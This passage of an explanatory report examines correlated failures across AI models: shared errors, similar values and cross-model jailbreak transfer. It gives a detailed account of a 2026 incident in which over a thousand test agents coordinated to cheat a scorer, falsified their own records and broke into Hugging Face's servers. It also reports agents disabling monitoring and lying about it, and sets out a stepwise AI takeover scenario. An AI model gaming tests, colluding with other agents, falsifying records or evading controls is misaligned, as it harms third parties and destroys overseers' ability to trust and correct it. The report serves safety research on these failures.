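Whether to adjust for difficulty depends on how the correlation will be used. The unadjusted correlation matters for choosing monitors, because a hostile act that both monitors miss goes unnoticed whether they share a flaw or the act was hard to spot. The adjusted figure is more relevant to whether a flaw in one model's training would appear in another's.

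### What another developer's model adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. The same calculation gave 5.8 for human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models from eight families, all able to handle both images and text, were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent votes.

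Two studies measured how much of this similarity disappears when the models come from different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 15 models test questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave 15 models true-or-false claims and used probes, simple statistical tools that read a verdict from a model's internal activity.

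| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, general test questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Error correlation, harder test questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Error correlation, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both models accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |

The drop in the last row is small, and with a second kind of probe the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because correlation accounts for only part of the risk that two monitors accept the same false claim. If each accepts false claims at rate *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the rate at which both accept the same one is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20%, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Improving both monitors so that *p* was about 17%, with *r* still at 0.36, would reduce it by the same amount. Replacing a good monitor with a worse one from another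 company could therefore increase the risk.

Model family is also an unreliable guide to which models differ. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared fact-checkers built on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models. The larger Qwen model's errors were more like the Gemma model's than the smaller Qwen model's.

How similar two developers' models appear can vary greatly between tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.74. The average for those two and GPT-4o was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses drifted on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. They were the two best models tested, and the weaker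 ones had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. This goes against the trend for better models to make more similar mistakes, although 62 tasks is a small sample.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose choosing models by how they write. They compressed pairs of answers to everyday prompts, as one would zip a file, and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than apart. After adjusting for the answers' length and the characters they contained, they used this measure to predict which of 38 models would share wrong answers on unrelated tests. The relationship was modest but in the predicted direction on all ten tests. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou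 have not yet tried the method on agents.

Low correlations between pairs of systems don't rule out a failure of the whole group. Suppose three monitors each fail half the time. In one case, all three fail 25% of the time, and otherwise exactly one fails, with each monitor equally likely to be the one. In another case, none fails 25% of the time, and otherwise exactly two fail, with each pair equally likely. The correlation between any two monitors is zero in both cases, but the three never fail together in the second.

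Chen found that real models are closer to the bad case. In a larger sample of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that, for programs written by twelve models, majority voting was more reliable with a mix of models than with one model used repeatedly, but the gain was less than half what independent failures would have given.

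### Similar answers when nothing is right or wrong

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests with no single correct answer, such as writing a slogan. It converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. For the 25 models in the main analysis, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 would mean identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

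Any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated requests is a poor baseline for these figures. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the bottom of the range for different models.

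Some real sameness remained, since answers in the original data exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river for thousands of years, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics, and the researchers had no reliable human answers for comparison.

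*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) argues that programmers who use AI converge on the technical conventions they leave to the model, while their overall strategies can stay varied. The conventions may matter more for security, because a flaw in a default that everyone accepts would appear in thousands of otherwise different programs.

### Similar values

Models' values look even more alike than their answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten leading models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas and found that the values expressed in their choices correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the most capable models had similar values, while smaller or less thoroughly trained models varied more.

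Two models whose values correlate almost perfectly can still make different decisions. In the *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time on average. Models from the same developer agreed 77% of the time and models from different developers 72%, so sharing a developer made only a small difference. Models' stated values are also a poor guide to their choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the correlation between the two was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Statements of support for human oversight from all the leading models would therefore be weak evidence that they would all accept it.

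### Attacks that work on several models

An attack that hijacks one company's agents may also work on another's. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often text planted on a web page diverted an agent from its task. Attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1.

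The difference arises because GPT-5 was harder to hijack, so an attack strong enough to divert it usually worked on weaker models too. A varied population therefore protects well against weak attacks but much less against strong ones. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training spread more easily between models that represent text internally in similar ways. When one model was trained on another's harmless answers, attacks developed on the trained model became more likely to work on the other. The common practice of training on a competitor's output could therefore also spread the competitor's weaknesses.

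A hijacked agent might not be hostile in the strict sense, since it may not detect that it is acting against its owner. The owner still has much the same problem, especially if the agent's monitor has read the page that hijacked the agent and may be hijacked too.

### Whether they would turn hostile together

Two models can share most of their exam mistakes and still respond very differently to human control. A simple instruction stopped GPT-5 from resisting shutdown but did not stop Grok 4, even though both developers presumably trained on much of the same public text, so shared data does not determine every trait. Conversely, two models with unrelated arithmetic errors could both object to retraining because their developers had rewarded the same habits.

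A direct measurement would put models from many developers in the same set of situations, all of which offer a chance to weaken oversight, and record what each model did in each one. Comparing overall rates of resistance would not be enough, because two models that each resist in 10% of situations could both resist in the same 10%, in none of the same situations, or in about 1% of all situations if their behaviour was unrelated. Testing copies of a single model would show how much overlap to expect when the training is identical. The test would also have to include models monitoring other models, because a model that never resists control itself might still cover for one that does.

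Even this would show only whether existing models resist in the same circumstances. The probability models also depend on whether separate training efforts tend to produce hostile systems together. For that question, each training run counts as one observation, however many times researchers test the resulting model. A few dozen leading models, many of them successive versions from the same companies, are a small sample for estimating a rare trait. Researchers could instead train many small models, varying the text and the methods separately, to see which shared texts or methods make the models resist together. The result might not hold for much larger models, but the experiment would measure the correlation in hostility itself, which test scores can't do.

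## Incidents involving AI agents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident, but it left an unusually full record of what a large group of similar agents did when they had a chance to break the rules together. Three researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning (Wijk et al.).

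### How a test turned into an attack

On July 7, OpenAI began a large run of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a piece of software with a flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and let many of them run for days. It turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do.

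Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

The discussion began when one agent, having concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages. It found that it could create folders there and wrote a request for ideas as a folder name. Other agents replied in the same way. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

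Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. Although OpenAI had set up no such check, most of what the agents did next, including the attack, was an attempt to get past it.

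On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for private company data that might show how the scorer worked. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private files, and hundreds of others joined the attack. By that afternoon, an agent was running its own code on the servers. In all, about 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

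Most of the leading agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### Division of labour and sacrifice

An agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and began to assign work. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that led back to this agent. The agent divided the research into three projects: replacing the test software with an easier version, falsifying the records of the agents' work, and interfering with the scorer. During the attack on Hugging Face, other coordinators assigned agents to separate parts of the break-in.

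The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could call for a hold on an action, veto it, or claim ownership of a shared file. In one case, an agent waited for objections before replacing another agent's missing file, and the owner thanked it. The rules sometimes failed, as when one agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none arrived.

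Some experiments could make an agent fail its own task. The agents were trying to find out what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer, but by then that agent had stopped running. Several therefore left behind small programs that would report to the board. Such a program could cause the agent's answer to fail, and the agent could not benefit from anything the program revealed. Others agreed to crash the software they were supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. One agent volunteered for a test that might shut it down and never reported back, and the others warned each other not to repeat the test.

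Many volunteers had little to lose. Some had nearly exhausted their budgets, and others thought the scorer would reject them anyway because they had already seen their flag by the wrong route. One agent with a large budget hesitated, then decided that its prospects were probably near zero and that sacrifice was rational. Other agents pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. The agent that had proposed the reporting programs removed its own program shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

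Self-interest doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because they freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. OpenAI's explanation is that it trains its models to work together through an official tool, and that the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. The group could run experiments that a lone agent could not, because the experiments needed another agent to receive the results.

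### Who joined and who held back

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some took part only briefly. An AI model examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and recorded every motive it found:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
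| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment or filling a role | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. Still, almost every agent had a motive related to passing the test, and wanting to be free of human control was not among the motives.

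The agents knew they were breaking the rules. They often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that declined to take part at all, after judging the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Agents also would not deceive a person directly. When one asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

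Between three and six agents considered alerting people, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to do it and did not look for one, and a few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

None of the 1,200 agents reported the others, even though a plot that a single informer could ruin should become riskier for its members as more agents join. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of reporting, the chance of no reports would have been about 6 in a million. Either the true rate was far below 1%, or the agents' choices were not independent, and probably both. Some agents gave the lack of an easy way to contact a person as a reason for doing nothing, so providing one might have changed the outcome.

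The agents also falsified records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the records they examined. All of these cases were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The agents reasoned far less often about hiding from people. But human investigators would have to rely on the same records, so a method developed to cheat a scorer could also mislead them.

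An unfinished task fits this case best of the three explanations for an agent that won't stop, because the agents were acting to pass a test. They recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, so they had not misread them. There is also no good evidence that they objected to oversight itself. They were still hostile in the sense used here, because they knowingly acted against OpenAI's intentions, and they resisted control by getting around the barriers meant to contain them.

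### A crowd of copies

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore good evidence about large numbers of similar agents, but much weaker evidence about groups of varied agents.

The large number of agents made it more likely that one would start a message board. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would is 86%. The true chance per agent may have been higher. Other agents in the same run had started a less popular board five hours earlier, and OpenAI found that agents had been leaving each other notes in the package store since May.

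After that, one founder was enough to affect more than a thousand agents. The roughly 480 decisions behind the figure of over 90% were not independent, because the agents shared the same training and were reading the same messages. Participation was about 20% until an agent confirmed that the method for reading private files worked, and then it rose quickly. The agents also seemed to understand messages so terse that the investigators could barely follow them, perhaps because copies working on similar tasks already shared most of the context.

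OpenAI's report attributes much of the behaviour to training. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. Some of the training tasks were accidentally impossible or broken, and the model sometimes earned rewards by working around the problem. OpenAI also found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs. Every copy of the model in the test had learned the same behaviour, so their failures were correlated.

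A rough comparison suggests that the two models behaved differently. Of 1,196 records of agents that had used the board, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,074 from the research model. If 5% of the 700 attackers were copies of Sol, about 35 of the 122 Sol agents (29%) joined the attack, compared with 62% of the research model's agents. This is only weak evidence that a differently trained model would be less likely to join, because the percentages are approximate, the Sol agents may have had smaller budgets or arrived at other times, and both models came from the same company.

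On July 19, a third OpenAI model, with different later training, came across keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store. It used them to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. A failure can therefore spread between models that share a workplace, even if they were trained differently and the second model would never have started it.

To learn whether diversity among agents protects people, researchers would need to put agents from several developers in a similar situation and see whether any refused to join or reported the others. OpenAI's models are not the only ones that try to cheat. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* mentions a UK AI Security Institute study in which every model tested tried to cheat on hacking tasks at least some of the time.

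### What AI did for the defence

Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A language model sorted security alerts and helped pick out the ones that revealed the break-in. The company then tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days.

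Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes how odd it was that an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped the company respond. Others used the episode to argue for looser restrictions. In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, complains that the safeguards impaired defence, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says it is dangerous to rely on leading American models during an attack.

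Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that the Chinese model, the hero of some retellings, did not defend anything. The attackers had already got into Hugging Face's systems by the time the model read the logs, and it failed to identify them. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in the success of openly available models. In its own disclosure, the company was more careful than the retellings and stated that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

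This is still some evidence that variety among models helps. The commercial models all failed because they shared a policy of refusing such material, and a model with different restrictions could do the work. But any capable model without those restrictions would have helped, even if it wasn't Chinese or separately developed. When GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards similarly interfered with an analysis by Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI solved the problem by giving them a version of Sol without the safeguards.

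No other AI system stopped the attack while it was under way, and OpenAI was not using its ordinary monitoring during the test, so the incident was not a real trial of LeCun's idea that good AI would take down bad AI. OpenAI later ran its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the attack. In these preliminary trials, the system flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. That is encouraging, although finding an attack in records of one is easier than noticing it among a great deal of innocent work.

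People missed several chances to intervene, and because they were not looking for the agents, the agents did not need to be good at hiding. On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the package store as a message board during an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy use by agents then crashed the store on July 4. OpenAI replaced it, closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests three days later. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on July 17 and found out only on July 20 that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

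### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates the outside investigators could cover. It agreed with them on seven questions. Six were close to questions the investigators had already published, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The investigation concentrated on July 7 to 13. It left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and what they did inside OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published findings, and it limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty excerpts. Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they say so.

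On their second visit, the investigators estimated that their records covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI then supplied many more, and the final set of about 1,300 records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators also acknowledge feeling pressure in their judgement, because treating OpenAI harshly might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

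They had no access to the research model, so they could not rerun the situation with one part changed. Google DeepMind used this method to find that unclear instructions had caused Gemini's resistance. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a firmer instruction, a task the agents could complete or a button for reporting problems would have prevented the attack. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

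The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule it out. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, half-jokingly called their work a "slop-vestigation". Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, because that model might not have shared Sol's tendency to adopt the agents' point of view.

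### How close it came to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that its own program passed. By July, more than a thousand agents were cooperating on projects that outlived individual members and were learning to falsify records. Cotra fears that another jump of this size could lead to a takeover in the following way:

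1. Agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, which means that they keep running on its computers without its knowledge. Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that might find them.
3. The company goes on buying computing power and training better models, and the hidden agents recruit those models.
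4. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the agents control its operations and the development of their own successors.
5. By then, governments and armed forces depend on the company's systems, and the agents can seize power directly.

Parts of the first two steps have already happened. Between July 13 and 19, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, doubts that there was a hidden deployment during that week but points out that the public evidence does not rule one out.

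The motive is much less well established. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they made little effort to hide from people. Cotra accepts this but thinks they could easily have concealed more if people had been the ones they were trying to fool. Her scenario requires agents whose aims continue after the test is over, and the incident only partly fits that description. Agents did pass their work to successors and spend effort on the group's general abilities, but they still did so to get through ExploitGym. It is also unclear what "50% of the way" measures, since it is not a probability and two people who agreed about every fact could put the figure at 10% or 60%.

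Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was most struck by the agents' cooperation. He worries that AI systems may coordinate better and much faster than people do. The agents' performance gives this some support, though coordination was unusually easy for copies with one goal and a shared board. Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will look for the remaining holes.

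OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. It classifies the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software used in its commercial products.

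That result matters for customers, but it is less reassuring about Cotra's scenario, which begins with research models inside the company. Such models often run without the commercial safeguards, as these did. Also, if a company ran a hundred times as many agents, a hundredfold drop in the rate of break-ins would leave the expected number unchanged.

More dismissive readings circulated in July, before the detailed findings came out. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* answers three of them. The first was that OpenAI had staged or exaggerated the attack as marketing, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that another company discovered the breach first and reported it to the police. The second was that there was nothing to worry about because a statistical system has no intentions, but a company whose files have been stolen has the same problem whether or not the thief had intentions.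 The third was that the models were copying hacker stories from their training data. This may be partly true, but the agents' reasoning was mostly about a scorer, and a tendency learned from stories can still do damage.

Others were reassured that the attack did little harm. Astral Codex Ten objects that a version of this argument by the economist Tyler Cowen is like feeling the first light rain of a hurricane and deciding that the storm is mild. The comparison works only if we already have reason to expect later incidents to be worse. Rising capability is one such reason, but developers also learn from incidents, as OpenAI's later results with GPT-6 Astra suggest.

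### Other incidents in 2026

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case OpenAI disclosed, a model said that it did not answer to humans. Taken literally, this is an objection to oversight, and it is closer to one than any of the Hugging Face agents' recorded motives. But a single statement is weak evidence of a lasting aim, since models' stated values often fail to predict their choices. It would be stronger evidence if the model had also acted to escape control when its task gave it no reason to.

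ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Misreading the instructions might explain this, but not why one of the agents then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

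Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems in four incidents during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A mistaken belief that the targets were simulated therefore only partly explains the incidents.

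In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Unlike the Hugging Face investigators, the institute could still run the model, so it could test directly whether the model attacked because it didn't know the target was real. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed the situation and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. Ignorance was therefore not the main cause, and determination to finish the task is a better explanation.

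On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents posted complaints about the people they worked for. These posts are the weakest evidence of dissatisfaction in any of the incidents, even though they look like the clearest expressions of it. People set up the agents, wrote their instructions and could tell them what to post. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether a registered agent was an AI. Even an agent that nobody had prompted to complain might have been imitating the posts around it, or the many stories in which machines resent their owners.

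An AI agent's complaint is not resistance to human control. Before counting a Moltbook post as an objection to oversight, a researcher would need to see the agent's instructions, confirm that no person had asked for the post, and find the agent acting on its complaint somewhere other than a site made for such posts.

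## What experts estimate

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can work out how likely one is by counting past cases. Researchers have instead asked experts for estimates, or combined several smaller judgements into one estimate.

### A panel of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, so they can change their minds without deferring to a famous colleague. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

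Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance to qualify. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and from participants' recommendations, and 20% completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company, so probably few had seen unreleased models.

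The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about. The risks included AI systems pursuing their own goals in conflict with human goals, on which 125 members claimed expertise, and interactions between AI systems, on which 109 did. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, defines harm as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

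The experts estimated about a 17% chance that AI systems pursuing their own goals would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate fell to 9%. All 24 risks had estimates of at least 5% with these safeguards, and five stayed above 10%. Interactions between AI systems were not among those five, so the estimate for them was between 5% and 10%.

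The experts behind these averages disagreed a lot. Saeri and colleagues found that they differed most over how much probability to give the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no track record, such as misalignment. For another such risk, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. If all 120 experts on that subject answered, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points among individual estimates. Many estimates were probably close to zero, and some very high.

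The 17% is not the chance that AI systems will escape human control, because the category covers very different kinds of misbehaviour. One expert's example was a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database during a task. A large enough financial loss also counts as catastrophic, even if nobody dies. The figure for interactions is not the chance of a hostile outcome either, because that category includes accidental failures that spread from one system to another as well as collusion.

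The estimates for separate risks don't show how likely at least one catastrophe is, because that also depends on whether the risks are correlated. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the 18 catastrophes could only happen together, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this, but they think the catastrophes are probably correlated.

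In written comments, one expert worried less about the first human-level AI suddenly taking off than about many agents whose "emergent coordination, division of labor, and speed" would overwhelm human overseers. Another also expected many agents, but gave less weight to extreme outcomes because they thought the agents would have narrow goals and cause many smaller harms. A third thought interactions between AI systems mainly make other risks worse. Saeri and colleagues chose comments that made different points, so the selection doesn't show how common each view was.

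### Surveys of AI researchers

Among large surveys of AI researchers, the latest with published results dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15% of those contacted. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon".

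Some respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median of their 1,321 answers was 5%. Others estimated how likely the same outcome was to be caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The medians in the 2022 round were also 5% and 10%.

Those two medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The researchers who answered the second version probably gave higher figures because the question described a specific danger. If a change of wording can double the median, we can learn little about the risk itself from the difference between 5% and 10%.

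The average answer to the first version was 16.2%, far above the median. Since half the researchers answered 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that the headlines all said researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. They left out the disagreement and didn't mention that the question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

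Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at an event at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% to a slightly modified version of the question before hearing the discussion. They had chosen to come, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did, so the gap between the two groups could reflect self-selection, recent progress in AI, or both.

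Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question to 241 language models and compared their answers with those of the researchers in the 2023 survey. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. Their answers are weak evidence about the risk because the models probably learned from text that discusses earlier human estimates. Their errors are also likely to be correlated, as they are on other questions, so 241 models provide much less evidence than 241 independent opinions would.

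### Multiplying the ways to fail

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build an estimate by asking how humanity could survive. They describe four main ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make them so powerful.
- Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
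- Some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of each one's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose the chances of failure are 90% for scientific barriers, 80% for a ban, 50% for safe goals and 50% for oversight. If the failures are independent, the chance of destruction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 18%.

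The chance that oversight fails may well depend on whether the AI systems have destructive goals. A system with such goals could deceive its overseers, which would make oversight more likely to fail. But early signs of bad goals might put people on their guard and make oversight more likely to work. The table keeps the overall chance that oversight fails at 50% and changes only the chance that it fails when the systems' goals are destructive.

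| Chance that oversight fails if the systems' goals are destructive | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7% |
| 50% (independent) | 18% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 100% | 36% |

The last row is the closest match if the monitors are copies of the system they watch. Independently built monitors could lower the figure towards 18%.

The first two safeguards could also depend on the others. For example, a minor disaster caused by poor oversight might lead governments to agree on a ban. If we know only the four separate chances of failure and not how they are related, the chance of destruction could be anything from 0% to 50%.

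Cappelen and colleagues argue that nobody could rule out a significant risk without being unreasonably confident in these survival stories. Their argument depends partly on whether the four stories are independent. If they are, someone who gave each a 68% chance of working, which is not extreme confidence, would put the chance of destruction at about 1%. The argument is stronger if the stories tend to fail together.

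The 18% also depends on which stories are counted. A world in which hostile AI systems restrain one another doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. If we counted it as a fifth way to survive, with an independent 80% chance of failing, the 18% would fall to about 14%.

These figures aren't comparable with the Delphi panel's, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. Oversight with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would have a 0.5% chance of failing within five years and a 63% chance within a thousand. They also count humanity as surviving if AI systems rule politically but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives, so people could lose control of AI in a future that they count as survival.

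### Asking for the whole chain of events

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give no probability. They want anyone who predicts a catastrophe to describe the events that would lead to it and explain why each barrier along the way would fail. They illustrate this with a chain of events:

1. AI contributes to a dangerous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
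3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
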